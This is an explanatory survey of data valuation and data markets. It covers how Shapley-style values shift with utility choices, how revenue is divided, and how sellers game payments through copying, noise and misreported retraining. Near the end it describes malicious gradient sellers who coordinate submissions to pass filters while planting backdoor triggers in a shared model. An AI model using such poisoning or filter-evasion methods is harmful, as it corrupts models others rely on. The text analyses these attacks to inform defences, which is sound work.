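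The third decision was how heavily to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Diehl and Wilson scored each classifier by its true-positive rate minus a penalty times its false-positive rate, and varied the penalty from 1 to 1.5. A hospital rarely knows exactly how much worse a false alarm is than a missed case, so it could defend many values in that range.

Rankings for cleaning also changed, but less. The analyst's choice determined whether between 2% and 5% of records passed a filter that removed the lowest-valued 10%. In a dataset of 1,000 records, that is 20 to 50 records, so at least half of the 100 deleted records would be the same whichever option the analyst chose.

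### How a valuer could favour chosen contributors

Whoever calculates the values may have an interest in the result. For example, a platform might want to pay a partner more, or a buyer might supply some of the data itself. Because the values are linear, they can quickly compare different penalties for false positives.

Suppose clinic X's data finds more cases but also causes more false alarms. Its Shapley value is 0.12 for the true-positive rate and 0.05 for the false-positive rate. Clinic Y's values are 0.05 and −0.01, so its data reduces false alarms. If the performance measure is the true-positive rate minus a penalty times the false-positive rate, a penalty of 1 makes X worth 0.07 and Y 0.06, and they receive about $54 and $46 of every $100. With a penalty of 1.5, X is worth 0.045 and Y 0.065, and the payments become about $41 and $59. A valuer who favours Y can therefore increase its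 share by arguing for a higher penalty on false alarms.

The valuer can also search quickly over the other two decisions, because neither requires training more models. They can score the same trained models with several performance measures and keep the one that gives the best result. To choose a cut-off for tiny subsets, the valuer can store the average utility at each subset size, with and without each record, and then try every cut-off.

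A valuer can favour a whole group in this way. Diehl and Wilson drew random groups that each contained a tenth of the records and found that some choices raised a group's total payout. Outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect because each option is reasonable on its own.

One safeguard is for everyone to agree on the utility function before anyone sees the values. Diehl and Wilson also suggest recording how the valuer built the utility function and setting standards for particular fields to limit the options. An honest valuer could use the same search to report the highest and lowest payout each contributor would get under defensible choices of utility function.

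### Accuracy and predicted probabilities

Accuracy is a coarse utility function because it depends only on whether each prediction is right. With 100 validation records, it can change only in steps of one percentage point.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example with four validation records in *P-Shapley*. A model trained on a subset of the data gives their correct labels probabilities of 60%, 30%, 70% and 60%. After one more training point is added to the subset, the probabilities are 80%, 30%, 70% and 80%. The model gets three of the four records right both times, so the point contributes nothing to accuracy. The average probability of the correct label rises from 55% to 65%, so the point's contribution is 0.10 when that average is the performance measure.

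A utility function can also give more credit for improvements near certainty. For example, if the analyst squares each probability, a rise from 60% to 70% is worth 0.13 and a rise from 90% to 100% is worth 0.19. On four real datasets, Shapley values based on probabilities did better than those based on accuracy in uses such as finding bad data, and giving more credit near certainty could improve the results further.

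Xia and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. They state a theorem that the predicted probability always has at least as much entropy, a measure of information, as the right-or-wrong result. The theorem is false as stated, because under their definitions a probability spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of zero, while a result that is right half the time has an entropy of one bit. A right-or-wrong result does still discard information, as their example with four records shows.

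Switching to probabilities can also change what gives a training point a high value. A point can raise the average probability by making the model more confident in predictions that were already right. This helps a doctor who uses the probabilities to assess risk, but not a system that acts only on the predicted label.

Changing the performance measure can change Shapley rankings substantially. Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with log-loss, which is based on predicted probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the rankings under the two measures ranged from −0.59 to 0.67.

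### Noise in the validation set

Changing the validation records can change the values even if the performance measure stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that noise in these records pushed nearest-neighbour Shapley values towards zero, which they attribute to changes in which training points are nearest. When a validation record lies near the boundary between two classes, a small shift can give it neighbours with different labels, so positive and negative contributions cancel. For records far from the boundary, noise mainly reduces the number of training points with positive values. A buyer who adds noise to validation records to protect patients' privacy could therefore change what contributors earn.

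The proposed correction rescales the noisy values to match the spread of the original values, then shifts them until the same share is positive. The corrected values match the originals closely on both statistics, but much of that match follows directly from the rescaling and shifting. The correction also requires the values from the clean validation set, and anyone who has those could use them directly.

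### Which changes are reasonable

Some of this variation is intended. A hospital that cares most about missed cases should value records that help the model find them, even if another hospital would value the same records less. A contributor can dispute the hospital's priorities, but the values should depend on them. A payment that depends on a random seed or an arbitrary cut-off for tiny subsets is much harder to justify.

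Leave-one-out rankings do not depend on the treatment of tiny subsets or the scale of the score, but rescaling the score can still change the payouts, and randomness in training easily reorders the records. Diehl and Wilson found that Data Banzhaf's rankings barely moved when they varied the cut-off for tiny subsets, but were about as unstable as Data Shapley's when they rescaled the score or changed the penalty for errors.

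Tamine and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared Data Banzhaf with Data Shapley. In the credit dataset where the Shapley rankings for accuracy and the F1-score had a correlation of −0.47, the Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Only about two of the ten highest-valued records were the same under both measures with Data Shapley, compared with nine with Data Banzhaf. On another dataset, Data Shapley's rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.40 for Data Banzhaf. Data Banzhaf's rankings were not stable when the measure changed from accuracy to log-loss, with correlations ranging from −0.53 to 0.38.

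Small subsets may explain much of the disagreement between accuracy and the F1-score. Tamine and colleagues adjusted each model to predict "positive" at the rate found in the training data. If that rate had been the same for every subset, both measures would have depended only on the number of correct positive predictions and produced the same rankings. The rankings differed, so the rate must have varied between subsets. It probably varied most in the smallest ones, some of which contain only one class. Data Shapley gives the smallest subsets far more weight than Data Banzhaf does.

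They also offer a way to check a dataset before relying on its values. The analyst plots each record by two values, one for the share of validation records that the model correctly predicts as positive and one for the share that it predicts as positive, correctly or not. Accuracy, the F1-score and similar measures each correspond approximately to a direction on this plot, and the order of the records along that direction is their ranking under that measure. The robustness score measures how far the direction must turn, on average, before a chosen number of pairs of records swap places. It is close to 1 for a stable ranking and close to 0 for a fragile one.

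For 500 swaps among the 4,950 pairs in the credit dataset, Data Shapley scored 0.08 and Data Banzhaf scored 0.82. The check needs no extra training, but it does not cover log-loss, the measure that changed the Banzhaf rankings most.

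## Dividing a data market's revenue by measured value

A data market has to set what the buyer pays and how much of that goes to each seller. Shapley values can determine only the division, and only after someone has put a price on accuracy. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) lists a dozen studies that divide revenue among sellers by Shapley value. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) presents one of the most complete designs, which also sets the price.

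### Why data is hard to price

Agarwal and colleagues contrast data with advertising space on a web page. A slot can show only one advertisement at a time, so an auction can give it to the highest bidder and charge them the second-highest bid. Advertisers also know from past clicks roughly what a slot is worth.

Data costs nothing to copy, so a seller can supply every bidder, and nobody has to outbid anyone else unless the seller limits the number of copies. A dataset's value also depends on what other data the buyer has. Buyers can't judge its quality before using it. Past sales are a poor guide to what it is worth to a new buyer, because a set of satellite images might predict the price of one financial product and be useless to a logistics company.

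The researchers propose letting buyers bid for accuracy instead of datasets. In their main example, shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors, and a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock. The company doesn't know which shops' counts would help, but it knows what a bad forecast costs, such as $10,000 a week for having 10% too much or too little capacity, so it can offer, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement.

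### One sale, step by step

1. The market sets a price per percentage point before it sees the buyer's bid.
2. The buyer brings a prediction task, such as a record of past demand, and bids an amount per percentage point.
3. The market allocates data. If the bid is at least the price, it uses all the sellers' data unchanged. If the bid is lower, it degrades the data by adding noise or masking entries, and does so more heavily the further the bid falls short.
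4. The market trains a model on this data and gives the buyer the predictions. The buyer never receives the data, so it can't resell it.
5. The buyer pays for the gain in accuracy.
6. The market divides the payment among the sellers by Shapley value, which it estimates from random orders.
7. The market updates the price for the next buyer.

The payment in step 5 follows a rule that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. If G(z) is the gain that a bid of z would have obtained, a buyer who bids b pays

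b · G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz.

Suppose the price is $1,000 per percentage point of accuracy, the full data raises accuracy by 30 points, and bids below the price get a proportional share of that gain. A bid of $1,000 then gets 30 points for $15,000, and a bid of $500 gets 15 points for $3,750. If a point is worth $1,000 to the buyer, an honest bid leaves a surplus of $15,000, while a bid of $500 leaves $11,250. If a point is worth only $500, an honest bid leaves $3,750 and a bid of $1,000 leaves nothing. Buyers do best by bidding honestly under this payment rule, provided that degrading the data never improves the predictions. If the market gives no data to buyers who bid below the price, a buyer who meets it pays the price times the gain, which is $30,000 here.

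To update the price, the market keeps a list of candidate prices, which start with equal weights, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each sale, it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and increases the weights of those that would have earned the most. As more buyers arrive, the average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned.

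However, a single price for all the data may be far from ideal. Suppose one buyer needs only the first of two datasets and would pay $1,000 per point, while another needs only the second and would pay $100. A low price undercharges the first buyer, and a high price leaves the second with badly degraded data. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because finding a separate price for each dataset would take too much computation. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) describes a similar but slightly more flexible market, where buyers bid separately for accuracy on different groups and each group has its own minimum price.

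The design assumes that sellers want only to earn as much as possible from data they already collect. It also assumes that they can't change the data's quality, don't know what the buyer will predict, and have no privacy concerns. Each buyer is assumed to use the market once, describe its task honestly, and not mind who else uses the data, although a hedge fund might pay extra for exclusive access. These assumptions are plausible for shops that sell anonymous visitor counts but less so for clinics, because patients care about privacy and a clinic can choose how carefully to check its records.

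### When a seller's value is negative

Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are three sellers, and C's data is mislabelled. Their combined data raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, so at $1,000 per percentage point the buyer pays $30,000. By Shapley value, A and B are each due about $21,667, while C owes about $13,333. If the market cannot charge C, it owes A and B $43,333 in total and is $13,333 short.

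Agarwal and colleagues define every seller's share as a number between 0 and 1, so their definition doesn't cover a seller like C. The market could deal with the shortfall in several ways.

| Remedy | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| Charge C | $21,667 | −$13,333 |
| Exclude C and recalculate | $15,000 | $0 |
| Pay C nothing and scale down the others | $15,000 | $0 |
| Treat harm as a positive contribution, then scale everyone down | $11,471 | $7,059 |

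Charging C makes the payments add up to the revenue and keeps all four Shapley axioms. It also gives sellers a reason to check their data. But few would join a market that might charge them, so the organiser would probably need a deposit from everyone. A and B each earn $6,667 more than if C had never joined, which rewards them for offsetting C's harm in models that nobody will use. The charge may also disappear under a different utility function, since scoring single points as a constant guess raised C's value to zero.

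The two remedies, excluding C and scaling down the other payments, give the same result here only because A and B are interchangeable. Suppose instead that a model trained on A and C scores 40% and one trained on B and C scores 60%, with the other scores unchanged. Scaling down now gives A about $11,538 and B $18,462, because C's errors do less harm when combined with B's data. Excluding C still gives them $15,000 each, which seems fairer, since A isn't responsible for C's errors. However, a seller with a negative average may still improve the full model, and excluding that seller would make the buyer's model less accurate. Neither remedy penalizes C for submitting bad data.

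The last remedy in the table, taking absolute values, comes from *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020), which argues that a point with a large effect in either direction is important to the model. In a test on flower measurements, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy when trained on the 35 points with the highest absolute values and 60% with the 35 lowest. This supports using absolute values to measure importance, but paying by them would give C $7,059 for wrong labels.

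Another approach is to measure the gain on the data used to fit the model. *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting* (Pinson, Han and Kazempour, 2021) proposes markets in which firms sell extra input variables, such as weather measurements, to a company that makes forecasts. An extra variable can't worsen a regression's fit to past data, because the regression can give it a coefficient of zero. No seller's value is then negative, but sellers of useless data get paid. With 100 observations, a variable made of random numbers reduces the squared error by about 1% on average. The proposed markets also pay for improvements in forecasts of new data. A useless variable can make those forecasts worse, so its value can again be negative.

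### Paying with a better model

Some collaborations have no revenue to divide. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose rewarding contributors with models, with better models for those who contribute more. They argue that hospitals mainly want better predictions, that there may be no clear source of money, and that some contributors with valuable data can't afford an entry fee. Because a model can be copied, one contributor's reward doesn't reduce what is left for the others.

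Sim and colleagues value data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. They avoid validation accuracy because contributors may disagree about the validation set. One hospital may care most about predictions for women and another about those for young patients. The reduction in uncertainty is never negative, but it can fail to reveal wrong labels. In the Gaussian regression models they tested, it depends on the inputs and not on the labels once the noise level is fixed.

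Rewards in proportion to Shapley value can leave a contributor worse off than if it had stayed out. Suppose contributor 1's data is worth 7 alone, contributor 2's is worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. If contributor 1 gets the full model, worth 8, contributor 2's proportional reward is a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, but contributor 2 could train a model worth 5 alone.

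The remedy is to make rewards less than proportional. Contributor i receives a model worth

(φ(i)/φ_max)^ρ · v(N),

where φ(i) is its Shapley value, φ_max is the largest Shapley value, v(N) is the value of the combined data, and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1, contributor 2 gets 4.8. Any ρ below about 0.92 makes joining worthwhile, and ρ = 0.5 gives a model worth about 6.2. With ρ = 0, everyone gets the full model, so contributing more brings no extra reward. Contributor 1 gets a model worth 8 in every case.

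To produce a weaker model, the organiser adds noise to the other contributors' labels and leaves the recipient's own data untouched, so the recipient can't improve the model by retraining it on that data. In tests with diabetes records and house prices, most reward models predicted better than a model trained on the recipient's data alone. Around 15% predicted worse, so a contributor can lose accuracy even when it should gain under the formula.

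*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) changes the scheme to measure contributions by relative improvements in a model's value. The ordinary Shapley value uses absolute improvements, so it gives more credit for raising the value from 10 to 12 than from 1 to 2, although the second improvement doubles it.

### Why a contributor with good data would join

A contributor that can already train a good model has the least to gain from a shared one. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the profit from joining with the profit from training alone. Suppose a clinic training alone would earn $100,000 from its model and spend $40,000 collecting the data, for a profit of $60,000. If the shared model would earn the clinic $130,000, joining is more profitable as long as the data it must contribute costs less than $70,000 to collect.

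If the organiser knows everyone's costs and wants only the most accurate model, the best contract gives every participant the full model and requires each to supply so much data that joining is exactly as profitable as training alone. The clinic in the example would supply data costing $70,000 and still make $60,000, so all the benefit of working together goes into making the model more accurate. An organiser who wants large contributors to gain from joining has to write that into the contract.

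Payments can make joining a data market more attractive to those with good data. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019), every participant both buys and sells. Each participant pays for the improvement over its own model, and a Shapley division determines its share of the money collected.

Suppose clinic X can reach 80% accuracy alone, clinic Y can reach 60%, and their shared model reaches 84%. If each clinic is charged $1,000 per percentage point of improvement, X owes $4,000 and Y owes $24,000, a total of $28,000. Ohrimenko and colleagues define the value of a group as the accuracy of its shared model plus each member's improvement. That value is 80 for X, 60 for Y and 84 + 4 + 24 = 112 for both, so their Shapley values are 66 and 46. X receives 66/112 of the money, or $16,500, and Y receives $11,500. After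 subtracting what each owes, Y pays X $12,500, about half of what the 24-point improvement is worth to Y, and X also gets a slightly better model.

The drawback is that everyone must first pay as if the shared model will be perfect, and the market later refunds the difference. Y would need to pay $40,000 upfront, which a small clinic might not have.

### What value-based pay rewards

The main argument for paying by value is that it rewards quality over volume. Ohrimenko and colleagues warn that a fixed price per data point could encourage people to collect large amounts of poor or fake data. If A, B and C each supplied the same number of records and were paid the same amount per record, C would get $10,000 for its wrong labels. Under value-based pay, the supplier of a small dataset can also earn a lot if the dataset contains something the others lack.

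The main argument against dividing revenue this way is that a seller's pay can fall because of what other sellers do. If A is the only seller, its data raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and earns $20,000. When B joins, A's share falls to $15,000, although its data is unchanged. If ten sellers, including A, all have the same data, each gets $2,000. This is reasonable for the buyer, because the duplicates add nothing, but a seller who spent $3,000 collecting the data loses money and couldn't have known in advance.

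Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of revenue. Suppose the buyer earns $30,000 if the model is at least 75% accurate and nothing otherwise. Only models trained on both A and B reach 75%, with or without C. If the utility function measures this revenue, A and B get $15,000 each and C gets zero. The total and the final model are the same as before, but C no longer has a negative value. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the gain function can include such thresholds, but the buyer would then have to reveal how its profits depend on accuracy.

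Sampling error can also make payments for identical data unequal. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for language-model data, uses only 64 random orders. If $20,000 were divided between two identical sources, each payment would typically be about $1,250 above or below the correct $10,000.

### Paying from a fixed budget

A platform often has a fixed sum to spend and can't force anyone to contribute. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that announces a payment rule and lets contributors, who know their own costs, decide whether to join. The paper looks for a stable outcome, in which no contributor would gain by changing their decision while everyone else's stayed the same.

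If the platform divides the whole budget by Shapley value, there may be no stable outcome. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that there is always one if it instead pays each contributor

budget × (value lost if the contributor leaves) / (total value),

provided that each contributor's cost is less than the budget. The numerator is the contributor's leave-one-out value among those who joined.

Suppose the platform's budget is $20,000, and two clinics have identical records that each clinic would spend $5,000 to prepare. Under the Shapley rule, both join and each receives $10,000, so the platform pays for the same information twice. Under the leave-one-out rule, a clinic that joins alone gets the full $20,000, but if both join, neither gets anything. The stable outcome is that one joins and the other stays out. This avoids preparing the same records twice, but the platform still pays $20,000,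 and the clinic that stays out gets nothing even though its records are just as good.

If no contributor's cost exceeds 10% of the budget, every stable outcome under the leave-one-out rule achieves at least 47% of the best value the budget could buy. As individual costs shrink toward zero, the guarantee approaches 50%, and no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more. The Shapley rule has a similar guarantee if contributors instead learn from repeated experience, so its weakness is instability more than poor results.

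These guarantees assume that extra data never hurts and that each contributor adds less as others join. A seller like C violates the first assumption, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that many natural payment rules then have no such guarantee. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) notes that leave-one-out payments exceed Shapley payments when datasets are more useful together than apart. The leave-one-out payments can then add up to more than the total value.

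### Who sets the price

When sellers set their own prices, the market may never settle. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with two sellers, one rich buyer who wants only the first seller's dataset, and many poorer buyers who could use either dataset. If the first seller charges the rich buyer a high price, the second wins the poorer buyers. The sellers then undercut each other, and neither runs out of stock, because data can be copied. This continues until prices are so low that the first seller earns more by returning to its high price, and the cycle repeats. In some markets of this kind, whatever the two prices are, one of the sellers could raise its revenue by at least 36% by changing its price.

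Letting the price per record rise with the quantity bought helps somewhat. There is then always a set of price schedules from which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a flat price. This guarantee is weak, but in simulations of news agencies selling data to firms that predict share prices, the sellers always reached fully stable prices.

A central marketplace that sets all the prices avoids this competition. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (2026), by Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, treats such a marketplace as a single seller and shows that prices that vary with quantity can earn up to twice as much as flat prices and are easier to calculate. The gain was much smaller in examples built from real data. Both papers assume that the information in different datasets simply adds up, which leaves out the overlap that makes revenue hard to divide.

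Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, connect the price of a model to the payments for its training data. The model's price covers overheads and data payments, plus a profit margin on the data. The data payments cover storage costs, plus a fraction ρ of the model's price (after removing the margin) that the sellers share by Shapley value. Ren and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to a single stable set of prices. By their formulas, the stable price of a model is

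(overheads + (1 + margin) · storage costs) / (1 − ρ).

With overheads of $2,000, storage costs of $1,000, a margin of 20% and ρ = 0.8, the model's price is $16,000 and the data sellers receive about $11,667. Raising ρ to 0.9 doubles the price to $32,000. The formula does not include the model's value to buyers, which determines only whether they accept the price. The Shapley values therefore affect how the sellers divide the money, while the total depends on costs and the designer's choice of ρ.

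## Copied data, false data and misreported costs

When a market pays by measured value, sellers can try to raise that value without improving their data. They can submit the same records under two names, add invented ones, switch data while the market calculates the values, or misstate what the data cost them. The Shapley axioms don't prevent this, because they take the list of players and the score of every subset as given, and sellers can influence both.

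### Selling the same data twice

Suppose sellers A and B hold identical records that are worth $20,000 to a buyer. Shapley value gives each of them $10,000. If A opens a second account and submits the same records again, the money is split equally among three identical datasets. A then collects $13,333 and B gets $6,667. With nine extra copies, A would collect ten elevenths of the money. Agarwal and colleagues use the one-copy case to argue that Shapley's axioms are not enough for goods that anyone can copy for free.

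Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that copying data never lowers a seller's total Shapley value and usually raises it. The proof assumes that data has diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing once the original is present.

This happens because, in a random order, only the first of A's copies to arrive can earn credit. The more copies A submits, the earlier the first one tends to arrive, and under diminishing returns, data adds more when it arrives earlier. In an example from the paper, a seller's data adds 3 on average to the empty set, 2 to one other seller's data and 1 to the data of both others. Its Shapley value is the mean, 2. One extra copy changes the weights on these averages from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the seller's total to 2.33. Further copies move the total towards 3,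 the value of the data on its own, but each adds less than the one before.

Without diminishing returns, copying can reduce the copier's pay. If A's and B's data were useless apart but worth $20,000 together, the credit would go to whichever arrived second. A copy would make A's data more likely to arrive before B's, cutting A's total from $10,000 to $6,667.

Under the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, a seller who submits the same data from two accounts gets the same total value as from one. Each copy contributes only to the half of subsets that lack the other, so each has half the original value. The total falls to three quarters of the original with three accounts and half with four. Under leave-one-out, adding a second account reduces the seller's total to zero.

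A and B each start with a Banzhaf value of half the revenue. After A submits its copy, each of the three datasets has a value of a quarter of the revenue, so A's total is still half. The three values add up to only three quarters, so $5,000 of the buyer's money is not paid out. If the market rescales the values to pay out everything, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common in practice, A again gets two thirds.

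Rescaling makes the first copy profitable whenever the sellers' data overlap and returns diminish. A's total before rescaling stays the same, but B's data is now added to subsets that contain A's data in three quarters of cases instead of half. B's value therefore falls, and A's share of the total rises.

Han and colleagues also tested copying with neural networks, using one copier and three to five honest sellers. The copier's share of the total payout rose under Data Shapley in every test, but they found the Banzhaf value robust to copying. Their sellers mostly held different data, so the honest sellers' datasets kept some value however many copies were present. When all the data are identical, the honest sellers' values shrink along with the copier's, and rescaling the values removes the protection against copying.

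### Why a market must hold money back

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers cannot both pay out all its revenue and make copying unprofitable. In the case of A and B, the market receives three identical datasets from unknown owners, so it has no grounds for paying more for one than another. If it pays out everything, each dataset earns a third, and anyone who owns two gets two thirds. To make A's copy unprofitable, the market can pay at most a quarter for each dataset and must hold back the remaining quarter, as the raw Banzhaf value does.

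Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value" that withholds more of the revenue. It keeps the usual Shapley weights on larger subsets but reduces the weight on each small subset to that of a medium-sized one. With three identical datasets, each gets a sixth of the revenue.

Agarwal and colleagues instead correct the Shapley payments directly. They measure how similar each dataset is to every other, from 0 to 1 for an exact copy, add up the similarities to get s, and multiply the seller's share by

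exp(−λ · s).

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = ln 2 (about 0.69), each exact copy elsewhere in the market halves the payment.

| Rule, with $20,000 of revenue | A without copying | A with one copy | B after A copies | Unpaid after A copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $10,000 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $0 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | $10,000 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $0 |
| Banzhaf, raw | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
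| Robust Shapley | $10,000 | $6,667 | $3,333 | $10,000 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | $5,000 | $3,333 | $1,667 | $15,000 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

The similarity penalty makes copying a clear loss for A, but honest sellers bear much of the cost. A and B each get $5,000 instead of $10,000 before anyone has copied anything, because their records match. Ten honest clinics with identical records would share about $39 of the $20,000.

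The penalty also applies to data that is similar but not redundant. A clinic whose records have a similarity of 0.5 to those of four others would lose three quarters of its payment, even if it supplied the only cases of a rare disease. The formula measures only how alike the datasets are, not whether their differences matter for the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the penalty encourages sellers to offer data unlike anything already on sale.

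A malicious seller can also use the penalty against a rival. In the table, A's copy costs A $1,667 and B $3,333. A might accept its own loss if it expected B to leave the market.

Sellers may alter their copies slightly to avoid detection. Paying by a semivalue such as the Banzhaf value doesn't require detecting copies, and Han and colleagues show that sellers gain little from small alterations. If no altered copy adds more than ε in value to data that already includes another copy, altering the copies raises the seller's total by at most ε per account. This bound is useful for light noise, but not for changes that give the copies real value of their own.

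If the market can verify who owns each account, it can treat everything from one owner as a single dataset, so a second copy earns nothing. The impossibility result no longer applies because the sellers are not anonymous. Verifying names is not enough, though, because a seller could pass a copy to a friend or a subsidiary.

### Diluting honest data with noise

A seller can take money from others by adding useless data instead of copying useful data. Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels to their small two-dimensional dataset, far from the records that the five-neighbour classifier had to predict. The added points were useless, but they reduced the total Shapley value of the original points by more than 25%. The Banzhaf values of the original points did not change, and those of the added points were zero.

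Random orders again help to explain the loss. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the nearest training point, and honest sellers supply ten points that all have the right label for a certain validation record. Another seller adds ten points that are farther from the record and have random labels. In half of all orders, a randomly labelled point arrives before any of the honest sellers' points. In half of those cases, the prediction is already right by luck when the first of the honest sellers' points arrives, so the honest sellers earn nothing. Their total falls by a quarter on average, and that quarter goes to the seller of the randomly labelled points.

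Noise is rewarded partly because of the utility function. Zhang and colleagues give an empty training set a score of zero, as if a model without data were always wrong, so a lucky guess looks like an improvement. If the empty set in this example scored 0.5, the same as a coin flip, the noise would earn nothing on average. Scoring the empty set as a sensible guess therefore removes much of the reward for noise, at least when there are only two equally common classes.

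The Banzhaf value protected the original points in their dataset for another reason. The distant noise could vote only in subsets with fewer than five nearer points, and those subsets have substantial weight in the Shapley average but almost none in the Banzhaf average.

### Switching data during the valuation

The market described so far holds the data and trains the models itself. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their records. Each computes its part of the training on its own machines and sends only the results to a central server. To calculate Shapley values afterwards, the server's operator asks the organisations to retrain on many subsets of their data, but can't see which records they really use.

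*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how an organisation can exploit this. The organisation trains honestly on its full data for the final model, then misreports during the retraining. A participant's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the subsets, and some of the weights are negative. The attacker improves the models with positive weights and sabotages those with negative weights.

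Suppose clinic A has two blocks of records, a1 and a2, and clinic B has one, b. The table shows each model's accuracy gain in percentage points and its weight in the total value of A's blocks.

| Blocks requested | Weight in A's value | Honest gain | Gain under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone, or a2 alone | +1/6 each | 10 | 16 |
| b alone | −1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| a1 and a2 | +1/3 | 16 | 16 |
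| a1 and b, or a2 and b | −1/6 each | 24 | 0 |
| All three | +2/3 | 30 | 30 |

If A is honest, its two blocks are together worth 14 points and B's block is worth 16. In the attack, A secretly trains on both its blocks when the server requests only one, and submits corrupted data whenever the server combines one of A's blocks with B's. A's value rises to 24 and B's falls to 6. At $1,000 per point, A gains $10,000, although the final model is unchanged.

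The weight is negative when A's blocks make up a smaller share of the subset than of the whole dataset. A supplies two of the three blocks in the full dataset but only one of the two in the pair a1 and b, so a good score for that pair lowers A's value and raises B's.

Truth-Shapley, the proposed defence, removes these opportunities by treating each participant's full dataset as one player. The server first calculates each participant's Shapley value, using only models in which each participant supplies all or none of its data. In the example, A's data gains 16 points alone and 10 when added to B's, so A's value is the average, 13. B's value is 17. The server then applies the Shapley formula again to divide A's 13 points between a1 and a2. A can still cheat in the retraining for this second step, but that only moves credit between its own blocks.

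In the first step, every model that A helps to train has a positive weight in A's value, so sabotaging one can only lower that value. Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then the best strategy if each participant believes its full dataset is the best it could use. That belief may be wrong. If A bought extra records and used them only when the server trained a model on A's data alone, it could raise that model's gain from 16 to 25 points and A's value from 13 to 17.5.

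Tests of the attack used three participants and 11 or 12 blocks of data, in 90 runs with a randomly chosen attacker. In the first setting, the participants had different records with the same variables. In the second, only the variables differed, and in the third, both the records and the variables differed.

| Method | Rise in attacker's value: different records | Different variables | Both differ |
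|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Data Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta(4, 1) Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest values were close to zero. Truth-Shapley's zeros follow from its formula, so the experiment confirms that the defence works as designed but doesn't test it against other kinds of cheating. When the researchers used the values from the first setting to choose the two best blocks for training, the attack reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5% with Data Shapley, while accuracy with Truth-Shapley stayed at 90.6%.

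Truth-Shapley does not prevent copying. It divides the full value among the participants and gives equal shares to those with identical data. If two organisations hold the same data and one registers twice, that organisation's share rises from half to two thirds. The method also assumes that the server can trust the data behind the final model.

### Getting paid for looking typical

Calculating Shapley values for every sale takes a lot of computation, so proposed markets often use a test that needs less. In a gradient marketplace, a buyer posts a learning task, and sellers submit gradients (suggested adjustments to the model) that they calculate from their private data. A broker rejects gradients that look suspicious, combines the rest and pays the sellers whose gradients it accepted. No such market operates at scale yet, but drug companies and hospitals already train models together in a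 similar way, without payments.

*Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) tested ordinary averaging and 11 methods designed to protect shared models from malicious participants. By default, three of the ten sellers were malicious. They submitted mostly useful gradients but tried to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer when its input contains a hidden trigger. The tests used five datasets of images, text and tables.

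The model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the right sellers got paid. The filters often rejected honest sellers whose data was unusual and accepted malicious sellers who had coordinated their submissions to look typical. The model could still perform well because the accepted gradients pointed in roughly the right direction.

For example, suppose seven honest clinics suggest adjustments of −4, −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 to a single model parameter, with an average of 1. One operator opens three fake accounts and submits 1 from each. The broker accepts the six suggestions closest to the median, which are the three fakes and the honest 0, 1 and 2. Their average is also 1, so the model gets the same adjustment as it would from the seven honest clinics alone. But the fake accounts get half the payments, and four honest clinics get nothing.

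The operator has to find out what a typical submission looks like. Song and colleagues simulated a seller who doesn't know this at first and learns it by seeing which submissions earn payment. The seller earned little for several dozen rounds, after which the broker accepted about 60% of the malicious submissions. The seller recovered its early losses after about 31 rounds, so the attack would be worthwhile for a seller who expects to stay in the market longer than that.

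The problem remained when the broker paid in proportion to each gradient's weight in the combined model instead of a fixed sum for acceptance. It became worse when honest sellers added noise to protect their patients' privacy, because the filters mistook the noise for bad data. Over repeated tasks, honest sellers who went unpaid left the market, so malicious sellers made up a larger share of those who remained. This last result follows partly from the researchers' assumption that only honest sellers leave.

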